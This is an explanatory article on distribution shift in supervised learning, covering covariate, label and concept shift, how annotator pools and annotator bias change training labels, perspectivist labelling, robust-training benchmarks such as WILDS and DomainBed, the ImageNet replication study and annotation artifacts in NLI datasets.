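# Distribution shift and annotator bias in training labels

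## Annotators, labels and distribution shift

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, x, with a label, y, such as a photograph with "cat", a comment with "offensive" or an X-ray with "fracture". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the trained model then predicts labels for new inputs. Most labels come from annotators, people who label, rate or write training examples, though a model sometimes does this work instead.

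Developers usually evaluate a model by splitting a dataset at random, training the model on one part and measuring its accuracy on the other, the test part. This accuracy is an estimate of how well the model will do in use, which assumes that training examples, test examples and future cases are all drawn independently from the same joint distribution P(x, y), the probability that a given input x occurs with a given label y. A random split makes this true of the training and test examples almost by construction, but it does not guarantee that future cases come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use.

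No method can handle every difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same, but every cat is now labeled a dog and every dog a cat. Nobody could detect this change from the new pictures alone. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what stays fixed, because a model can still use that.

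### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors into two terms:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input turns up. P(y|x), the labelling rule, is the probability of each label given an input.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the labelling rule stays the same. This happens when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs is then used on cartoons, because a drawn cat is still labelled as a cat. The idea dates back to work by Shimodaira in 2000, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023).

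Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. Medical diagnosis is the usual example, because a disease causes the same symptoms however many people have it. Suppose every patient has either flu or a cold, and fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 20% of colds. When flu accounts for one patient in ten, a feverish patient has about a 31% chance of having flu. In an epidemic, when flu accounts for half the patients, the chance is 80%. So label shift also changes the labelling rule, P(y|x), as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out. But anyone who knows the old and new label proportions can calculate the new rule from the old one.

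In concept shift, the labelling rule changes because of a change in what the labels mean or in the judgement behind them. For example, the same fizzy drink is called "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another. Similarly, when psychiatrists revise their diagnostic criteria, the same symptoms can get a different diagnosis.

Authors use "label shift" in two senses, which causes much confusion. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers in natural language processing, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) use it for a change in P(y|x) and note that others call this concept shift. The textbook chapter and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use it only for a change in P(y). The second usage is safer because "concept shift" already covers the first.

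Each kind of shift requires different data to correct. Developers can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to training inputs that resemble the new ones, which requires only unlabelled inputs from the new setting. For label shift, they can often estimate the new label proportions from the model's own predictions and reweight the training examples to match. Neither method corrects concept shift, in which the labelling rule itself changes. The textbook chapter recommends updating the model on fresh data when the rule drifts slowly, but after an abrupt change developers can do little better than collect new labels and start again.

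### The annotators in the formula

Concept shift can occur without any change of fashion or region. It also arises when different people do the labelling, and Hupkes and colleagues list disagreement between annotators among its causes. Suppose annotator a has a personal labelling rule P(y|x, a) and does a share w(a) of the work, with all the shares adding up to one. An annotator pool is the set of annotators behind a dataset together with these shares. If examples reach the annotators at random, the pool's labelling rule is a weighted average, summed over all annotators:

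P(y|x) = Σₐ w(a) P(y|x, a)

A change in the mix of annotators can change a comment's most likely label, even if each annotator's judgment stays the same. Suppose strict annotators mark the comment "You're being ridiculous" offensive 90% of the time, and lenient ones 20%. If the strict annotators provide four fifths of the labels, the probability of "offensive" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. If the lenient annotators provide four fifths, it falls to 34%, and "not offensive" becomes the more likely label.

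This kind of concept shift is annotator-pool shift, in which the training labels come from one pool of annotators and the test labels from another. It doesn't change the inputs, so a developer who monitors only incoming text or images will miss it. A random split also hides it, because each annotator's work ends up in both the training and test sets. *INFOTABS* (2020), which introduced a dataset of statements about tables, reports that between 1,647 and 1,800 examples in each of its four held-out parts came from annotators who had also worked on the training part. A test with this overlap measures how well a model reproduces the habits of annotators whose work it was trained on.

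The formula is simplest when the shares w(a) are the same for every input. If some annotators mainly see one kind of example, the shares depend on the input, and w(a) becomes w(a|x). If annotators write the examples themselves, a new pool of annotators changes both factors of the joint distribution, the distribution of inputs and the labelling rule.

Adding the annotator's identity to the input makes the problem look easier, because P(y|x, a) then stays fixed and only the mix of annotators changes, which is a covariate shift. Hupkes and colleagues describe the same approach for subject areas, where "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, and a tag naming the product resolves the contradiction. However, reweighting for covariate shift works only if every kind of input in the new setting had some chance of appearing in training, so it doesn't work for annotators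 who had no chance of contributing to the training data.

### Bias, error and ambiguity

Two annotators can give different labels to the same example for several reasons, and only some of those reasons belong to the annotators. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate them. An observed label is the true value plus an error ε, and the error has three parts:

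ε = β + ρ + σ

The term β depends on the example and captures ambiguity that an annotator cannot remove by taking more care. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk, and careful readers may disagree. The term ρ depends on the annotator and persists from one occasion to the next. Someone without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it comes up. The term σ varies from moment to moment. An annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may still click "false" when tired.

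For tasks such as spotting offensive language, Chew and colleagues add a fourth term, δ, for differences in what annotators believe is the right answer. Two people may consistently apply different thresholds for offence. Annotator bias, meaning a systematic and repeatable tendency of an annotator or group, covers both ρ and δ. The distinction from random error matters for distribution shift because collecting more votes from the same pool tends to cancel out slips of attention, but not a habit that most of the pool shares.

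Chew and colleagues applied the model to a dataset in which four annotators had judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other. The annotators explained their answers in writing and, two months later, judged the pooled answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the log-odds of an error varied most between examples, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs, but the researchers used the pattern of annotations to identify ambiguity, which inflates that figure by an unknown amount.

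They then counted as errors only the answers that the annotators themselves later rejected. The variation between examples fell almost to zero (0.05), and the variation between annotators rose to 1.19. Four people is a small sample for estimating how much people differ, but the reversal is large and came entirely from changing what counted as correct. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that the field has neither a theory nor a reliable method for telling an error from a plausible alternative reading.

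Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, observe that researchers conflate the statistical sense of "bias", distance from the expected value, with the social sense, prejudice against a group. If the average label of the pool counts as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but this describes the labels and doesn't show that the annotator is prejudiced or mistaken. The annotator may belong to the community that a comment is about and understand it better than the other annotators do, in which case any prejudice is in the average label.

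### How datasets get their labels

The shares w(a) matter because real pools are seldom large, with work divided evenly among annotators. If they were, pools drawn from the same population would differ little. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three language-understanding datasets whose examples annotators had written: MNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They put the usual ratio at about one annotator for every hundred to thousand examples, and the work was divided very unevenly.

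| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share of the most active annotator | Share of the five most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% |

Other projects show much the same pattern, including some that relied on volunteers. The *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, had a median of 15 annotators per language, and in 12 languages the five most active annotators wrote everything. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a set of Icelandic blog comments, 170 people contributed an average of 113.7 annotations each, but the median was 27.5. The people who sign up also differ from the people a model will serve. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, are younger and more often white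 than the US population.

Few annotators label each example. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that when researchers assigned only some of their annotators to each example, most assigned two. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) reports that crowdsourced hate-speech data typically has about three annotators per example, often with a majority vote deciding the label.

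Such a vote produces a gold label, the single label that developers treat as correct for an example. It is also a hard label, because it puts all the probability on one class. A soft label gives each class a probability, usually its share of the votes, so two votes out of three for "offensive" become 67%. Annotators can also state their own probabilities, which researchers then average, as in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that a plain average equals the expected answer of a voter picked at random. A soft label is therefore a small-sample estimate of the pool formula with equal shares.

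Merging votes by simple majority exaggerates whichever way a pool leans. With three independent votes from each pool in the earlier example, the 76% chance of an "offensive" vote becomes an 85% chance of an "offensive" gold label, and the 34% chance becomes 27%, which widens the gap between the two pools.

### The perspectivist idea

Perspectivist training keeps each annotator's judgements separate and treats their disagreement as information. The model learns to predict either the spread of answers or each annotator's answer, the two goals given in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026).

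In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named their proposal "data perspectivism" and distinguished two versions. Weak perspectivism gathers many judgements and then reduces them to one label, while strong perspectivism keeps them all through training or testing. Basile and colleagues drew on older work, notably a 2015 article in which Aroyo and Welty argued that annotators' disagreement often reflects a range of reasonable interpretations. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two answers cannot both be right.

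Basile and colleagues extended the idea beyond matters of taste, citing the grading of ovarian cancer slides, where agreement between pathologists reached a kappa of only 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also connected the idea with distribution shift, suggesting that a model that does markedly worse on data from elsewhere may have "overfitted" the ratings of an unrepresentative set of people, and that a perspectivist approach might reduce this risk. They recommended the approach but acknowledged that the impact of some of their recommendations still needed sound evaluation. The pool formula gives one reason for caution, because keeping every vote preserves the views of the annotators who took part but adds no information about those who did not.

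## Why accuracy falls in a new setting

A model can lose accuracy in a new setting because it receives inputs that were rare in training, because it relies on a feature that predicted the label only in the training data, or because people in the new setting label the same inputs differently. Researchers call the training setting the source and the new setting the target. A domain is a body of related data, such as the X-rays from a single hospital.

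### Inputs that were rare in training

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training examples, so a kind of input that is rare among them has little influence on the model. Suppose a hospital trains a fracture-detection model on 900 X-rays of adults and 100 of children, and the model misreads 5% of the adults' X-rays and 30% of the children's. Its average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. At a second hospital, where half the patients are children, the error rises to 17.5%, even though radiologists there label fractures in the same way.

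Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each training example according to how much more common its input is in the target than in the source:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Each child's X-ray gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each adult's gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The 100 children's X-rays then count as 500, and so do the 900 adults'. The weighted training error is 17.5%, the same as the error at the second hospital. The method works because p_source(x) × w(x) = p_target(x), so a weighted average over the source equals a plain average over the target. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) applies the same identity to labels instead of inputs.

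The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on 100 X-rays. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives only about 360 for the whole set of 1,000. If the first hospital had treated no children, p_source(x) would be zero for children's X-rays and their weights would be undefined.

Importance weighting cannot correct for a change in the labelling rule, because the weight depends only on the input. The mostly strict pool in the earlier example marked the comment "You're being ridiculous" offensive 76% of the time, and the mostly lenient pool did so 34% of the time. If the training data contain 100 labels for it from the strict pool, a weight of w changes the totals from 76 "offensive" and 24 "not offensive" to 76w and 24w, so the offensive share stays at 76%. To reach 34%, a developer would have to make the weight depend on the label too, multiplying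 each "offensive" label by 0.34/0.76, or 0.45, and each of the others by 0.66/0.24, or 2.75. But calculating those weights requires the 34% figure, which can only come from the lenient pool's labels.

In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) estimate how a model's performance changes in a new setting without using labels from that setting. They assume that the labels shift together with only a few features of the input. For example, more customers may cancel a service in some states and fewer in others, while the other characteristics of those who cancel in a given state stay the same. On real datasets, the method's estimates of the change in performance had up to 66% less error than those of standard methods.

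That assumption doesn't help when new annotators label the same comments. Under the conditions that guarantee a unique answer, unchanged inputs imply an unchanged labelling rule, so the method would find no shift.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training setting but not in the new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions the textures and backgrounds of photographs as common examples.

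Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, shows how ordinary training can favour a shortcut. The task is to sort the digits into two classes. A digit's shape indicates the correct class 75% of the time in every domain, because the dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They also coloured the digits so that colour indicates the correct class 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third.

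Suppose a model trains on equal amounts of data from the first two domains. Colour is right 85% of the time on average and shape 75%, so colour is the better guide whenever the two conflict. The most accurate rule for the training data is therefore to follow colour and ignore shape. This rule is only 10% accurate in the third domain. Following shape would be 75% accurate in all three domains, but it is ten points less accurate than following colour in training.

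*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments in which accuracy was high in the first two domains and poor in the third. Adding another domain with the usual link between colour and label left a wide accuracy gap between the worst domain and the typical one. The gap narrowed greatly when the added domain reversed that link.

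Some shortcut failures are covariate shift and others are concept shift. When a model fails to recognise a cow on a beach, the shift is covariate because the input is unusual but the labelling rule is unchanged. Colored MNIST is an example of concept shift. Shape leaves the label uncertain in this dataset, and colour carries real information about it. When shape and colour indicate different labels, the colour is right 65% of the time in the training data but less than 4% of the time in the third domain, so P(y|x) has changed. A shortcut adds most to training accuracy where the legitimate features leave the label in doubt, as they often do for offensive language. Annotators who write examples can also introduce shortcuts through their habits of phrasing.

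### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed how these causes combine. For a task with two classes, and any predictor h that a training method could produce:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h in the source and the target. The divergence, d(S, T), measures how differently the available predictors behave on the two sets of inputs. ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap between how often any two of these predictors disagree on source inputs and how often the same two disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, the one with the lowest total of source and target error. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a term for sampling error to the bound.

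The proof compares h with the best joint predictor, h*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target is at most ½ d higher than in the source, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors in the source and target.

New inputs increase the divergence, since two predictors that agree on adults' X-rays may disagree on children's. Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the labelling rule is the same in both settings and is among the available predictors.

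Shortcuts also enlarge the divergence. Suppose the only available predictors for Colored MNIST are "follow colour" and "follow shape". They disagree on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the images in the third domain, so ½ d is 0.375. The best joint predictor follows shape and errs 25% of the time in each setting, so λ is 0.5. For the predictor that follows colour, the bound on error in the third domain is 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5, or 1.025, while the true error is 0.9. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing.

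**A changed labelling rule** increases λ. Suppose two annotator pools label the same comments and their gold labels differ on 20% of them. The divergence is zero because the inputs are identical. But no predictor can match both pools on a disputed comment, so λ is at least 0.2. If some available predictor matches one pool perfectly, λ is exactly 0.2. A model with 5% error on the first pool's labels then has between 15% and 25% error on the second pool's. If every label flips, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, every predictor's two error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1.

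Unlabelled data give no estimate of λ. An earlier version of Ben-David and colleagues' bound includes a separate term for the difference between the labelling rules in the old and new settings, but they expected this difference to be small in practice. One of their examples was a spam filter applied to a new user. They assumed that users generally agree about what is spam, but people agree less about what is offensive.

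The bound inspired methods that learn features with similar distributions in the source and target. But *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that these methods also change λ, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a smaller divergence may not help if no predictor does well in both settings. Concept shift is also hard to define when the source and target inputs barely overlap, because an input that never occurs in the target has no target labelling rule to compare with the source rule. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a definition that still works in this case and gives methods for estimating covariate and concept shift from real data.

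### ImageNet, collected again

Annotators can also change the inputs by deciding which examples enter a dataset. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, is a collection of photographs in classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". Its creators gathered candidate photographs from the web and asked several annotators to select the ones that matched each class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the same procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Existing models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

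Each extra point of accuracy on the original test photographs went with about 1.1 points on the new set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation that accuracy fell because researchers had spent years tuning their models to the original photographs. If that were the cause, newer models should have gained little on the new set.

Recht and colleagues then examined selection frequency, which is the share of annotators who say that a photograph matches its class. The researchers built three test sets from the same candidates, using a different selection rule for each, and removed incorrectly labelled photographs from each set by hand.

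| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the selection rule changed accuracy by almost 14 points, even though the photographs came from the same source and had correct labels. The 11.8-point drop on the matched set remained puzzling. The original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the matched set's, so by this measure the new photographs should have been no harder.

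Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the small number of votes per photograph. Recht and colleagues had estimated each photograph's selection frequency from about ten annotators. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to searching for coins that always land heads by tossing 100,000 fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. About 98 will pass, even though all of them are fair. In the same way, some ambiguous photographs get high selection frequencies by luck. The candidates for the new set included more ambiguous photographs than ImageNet did, so more of their high frequencies were due to luck.

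Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. In one version, n annotators judge each photograph. A fraction n/(n + 4) of the new test set then has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. That fraction is 71% with ten annotators and 91% with forty.

They then collected new judgements from 40 annotators per photograph. Selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder after all. After correcting for this difference and the remaining noise in the votes, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. When they rebuilt the test set using five of the original annotators per photograph instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

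About 70% of the apparent loss of robustness therefore came from how the researchers used annotators' votes. Errors in the votes can make the test set harder even if annotators are unbiased and the errors average out to zero, because the selection rule favours photographs whose errors happen to be positive.

### Group-robust and invariant training

Researchers have tried to make models more robust by changing what training optimises. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) can produce a model that performs well on average but badly on part of the data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet model with an error of about 24% on average but about 80% on some classes.

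Group-robust training divides the data into groups and minimises the error of the worst one. If L_g(θ) is the average loss of group g for a model with parameters θ, a common method, Group DRO, solves:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

In practice, training repeatedly gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses. Concentrating on the worst case can be too pessimistic, so Zhang and colleagues consider only label proportions within a set distance of those in the training data.

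Invariant training favours features that work the same way in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. In Colored MNIST, IRM penalises relying on colour because colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy in one training domain and 80% in the other, whereas shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in both. A simpler method, CORAL, penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features.

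*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods on ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. The table shows five of these datasets. The "No shift" column gives the comparison score for ordinary training, and the other scores are for the new setting.

| Dataset and measure | No shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
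| iWildCam: animal species at new camera sites, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW: land use in later satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon: sentiment of reviews by new users, accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments: toxicity of online comments, accuracy for the worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

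The comparison scores were not all measured the same way. For FMoW, the score without shift comes from a model that was trained on data from both settings and evaluated on the same test set. Its higher score shows that the new images were not simply harder and that one model can do well in both settings, so λ is not the main obstacle. For CivilComments, the 92.2% score is an average over all comments, so the gap includes any difference in difficulty between groups. The Camelyon17 scores in the new hospital varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence of which method is best.

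CivilComments was the only dataset with a clear gain. Its test groups also appeared in the training data, in different proportions, so Group DRO could give more weight to the worst-performing group. CORAL and IRM gained there because Koh and colleagues had also sampled minority-group examples more often in training. On the other datasets, the test data included at least some domains that were absent from training.

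Likewise, group DRO can protect a minority group that contributes to the training labels, but not people outside the annotator pool. If two groups give the same comment opposite labels, a single prediction still cannot match both.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar result with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. They compared nine methods under identical conditions, training 45,900 networks. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in new domains, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for Group DRO. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average with any of the three procedures they used to choose settings.

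On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over tests that treated each domain in turn as the new one. IRM did better, at 70.2% to 58.5%, only when the researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the new domain. IRM could find the invariant feature, but the training domains alone did not reliably show which settings would let it do so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method assumes some kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance.

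Later work offers partial explanations for these results. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties can raise ordinary training error and so hurt performance in both settings. It proposes reducing the penalty only while training error stays at its minimum. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for not accounting for pretraining, a network's earlier training on other data. For example, cartoons are not a new domain for a network that has already learned from many of them.

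This objection has grown stronger as pretraining datasets have become larger. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. It suggests that the benchmarks are too easy for models such as CLIP, possibly because the huge collection of captioned images CLIP was trained on included the test images. The comparisons from 2020 are therefore better evidence about the training methods than about how robust current models are.

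### Does accuracy in one setting predict accuracy in another?

If special training methods add little, developers might choose the model that is most accurate in the source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong support for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. Source and target accuracy rose together across many models with different architectures, amounts of training data and training times. This held for many shifts, including new versions of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

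Accuracy can fall sharply in a new setting even when the ranking of models is reliable. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet results predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the old test set will score 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% will score 57.5%. The better model stays ahead, but both lose more than 11 points. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations between accuracy in the old and new settings for some artificial image corruptions and for the Camelyon17 tissue slides, which come from different hospitals.

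Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can even make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises. They also proved conditions under which this combination gives a linear classifier a large target error. Random labelling errors are one source of noise, so careless annotation may harm robustness even when it barely affects accuracy on a test set from the source setting.

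A change of annotators can break the relationship between accuracy in the source and accuracy in the target, even without any noise in the labels. Suppose two pools of annotators give each comment one of two labels and disagree on 20% of the comments. If a model improves by ten points on the undisputed comments, its overall accuracy rises by eight points under either pool's labels. If it instead gets ten points better at predicting the first pool's labels on the disputed comments, its overall accuracy rises by two points under the first pool's labels and falls by two under the second's. Accuracy in the source predicts accuracy in the target only as long as most improvements come from examples on which the pools agree.

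Developers who have no labels from the new setting can also try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs, such as its confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) says this remains highly challenging because a shift distorts the predictions the estimate relies on. It proposes using a second, broadly trained model as a guide. When the annotators change, this helps only if the second model's judgements are closer than the first's to those of the new annotators.

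### How common concept shift is

Most evidence on how often labelling rules change is indirect. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) states that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. The mixture is unknown because any of the three can cause a fall in accuracy, and separating them requires labels from the new setting.

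*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes covariate shift as prevalent in computer vision, where good human labels are consistent across images, and concept shift as prevalent in tabular data, such as records of people's age, work and income. Its experiments tested methods for handling shifts between places, using 7,650 pairs of source and target locations in three tabular datasets. The test was large, but it didn't measure how common concept shift is across machine learning as a whole.

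The claim about vision depends on how clear the labels are. Recht and colleagues note that many ImageNet classes have no exact definition and that the choice of annotators, their pay and the format of the task can affect the labels. For tasks that require judgement, such as rating toxicity, there is even less reason to expect consistent labels.

Concept shift arises in tabular data because the table omits something that affects the outcome. For example, if a table records people's education but not local wages, the same education will predict a different income in another city. The same explanation applies to annotators, because most labelled datasets omit them too.

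## When annotators write the examples

A dataset can reveal information about its annotators even if it omits their names, especially when they wrote the examples. In many language datasets, an annotator receives a label and writes a text to fit it. The wording then depends on both the label and the annotator's habits, so it can be used to predict the label and identify who wrote the text.

### Clues to the answer

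Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed annotators the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. MNLI used a similar procedure with premises from more varied sources, including fiction and telephone speech. Choosing the right label should require the premise, because "A woman is sleeping" is true given some captions and false given others.

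Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples and 53.9% of the MNLI ones, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%. The researchers called the patterns behind this result "annotation artifacts".

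Many artifacts look like shortcuts for writing quickly. To contradict a caption, annotators added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people were sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. The word "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailment, annotators replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a more general one such as "animal", and for neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or an adjective such as "sad". Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral.

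Models that were also given the premise did much better on examples where these clues worked. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates that the label is one of the other two.

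Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their model beat always guessing the most common label by 35 points on SNLI and about 20 on MNLI. In five other datasets, annotators only labelled pairs that researchers had assembled automatically. The model gained nothing on three of these and five to seven points on the other two, although these datasets were also much smaller, so the model had less to learn from. It gained 21 points on a dataset generated from templates, so people are not the only source of such clues.

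Annotators pick up some habits from the examples in their instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated entailment by pairing "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", and Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one short word pattern, and about 60% of the examples that annotators then wrote repeated it. For two of the datasets, the researchers also tested instructions without examples, and the pattern was much rarer.

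Developers can reduce the influence of artifacts during training, but the effect may be modest. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes giving less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model classifies easily. On SNLI, this cut a measure of agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0% and changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. Newer datasets can avoid the most obvious clues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, large language models scored only 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Such a result is stronger evidence when the model has trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, because otherwise it has had no chance to learn patterns in how those annotators write.

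### Clues to the author

Individual annotators also have their own habits, which can matter even when they partly cancel out across the pool. Suppose Ana and Ben write equal numbers of questions with four options each. Ana makes the correct option the longest 70% of the time, and Ben makes it the shortest 70% of the time, with the remainder spread evenly over the other options. Across the dataset, the longest option is correct only 40% of the time, and so is the shortest. A model that can tell Ana's phrasing from Ben's can reach 70% accuracy without understanding any question. On questions by a third annotator, who has no such habit, its accuracy would fall to 25%.

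When a text reveals which annotator wrote it, that annotator's share in the pool formula, w(a|x), is close to 1, so the model can apply their labelling rule instead of the pool's average.

Geva and colleagues tested for this in MNLI and in two much smaller multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They further trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on each dataset.

They began by adding the author's ID to each example, which raised accuracy on all three datasets.

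| Dataset | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 0.0000005 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance. The gain on MNLI is small but reliable, and the ID alone is unlikely to explain it, because each annotator was asked to write hypotheses of all three kinds. The ID helps because the same words suggest different labels when different people write them.

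Models in real use don't usually receive an annotator's ID, so Geva and colleagues next trained BERT to identify an example's annotator from its text. It chose among the dataset's five most active annotators and "other". They measured success by F1, which combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that annotator. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five CommonsenseQA annotators, 0.8 for the most active OpenBookQA annotator and below 0.5 for the MNLI annotators. The model may have used subject matter as well as style, since annotators wrote their questions from particular facts or concepts.

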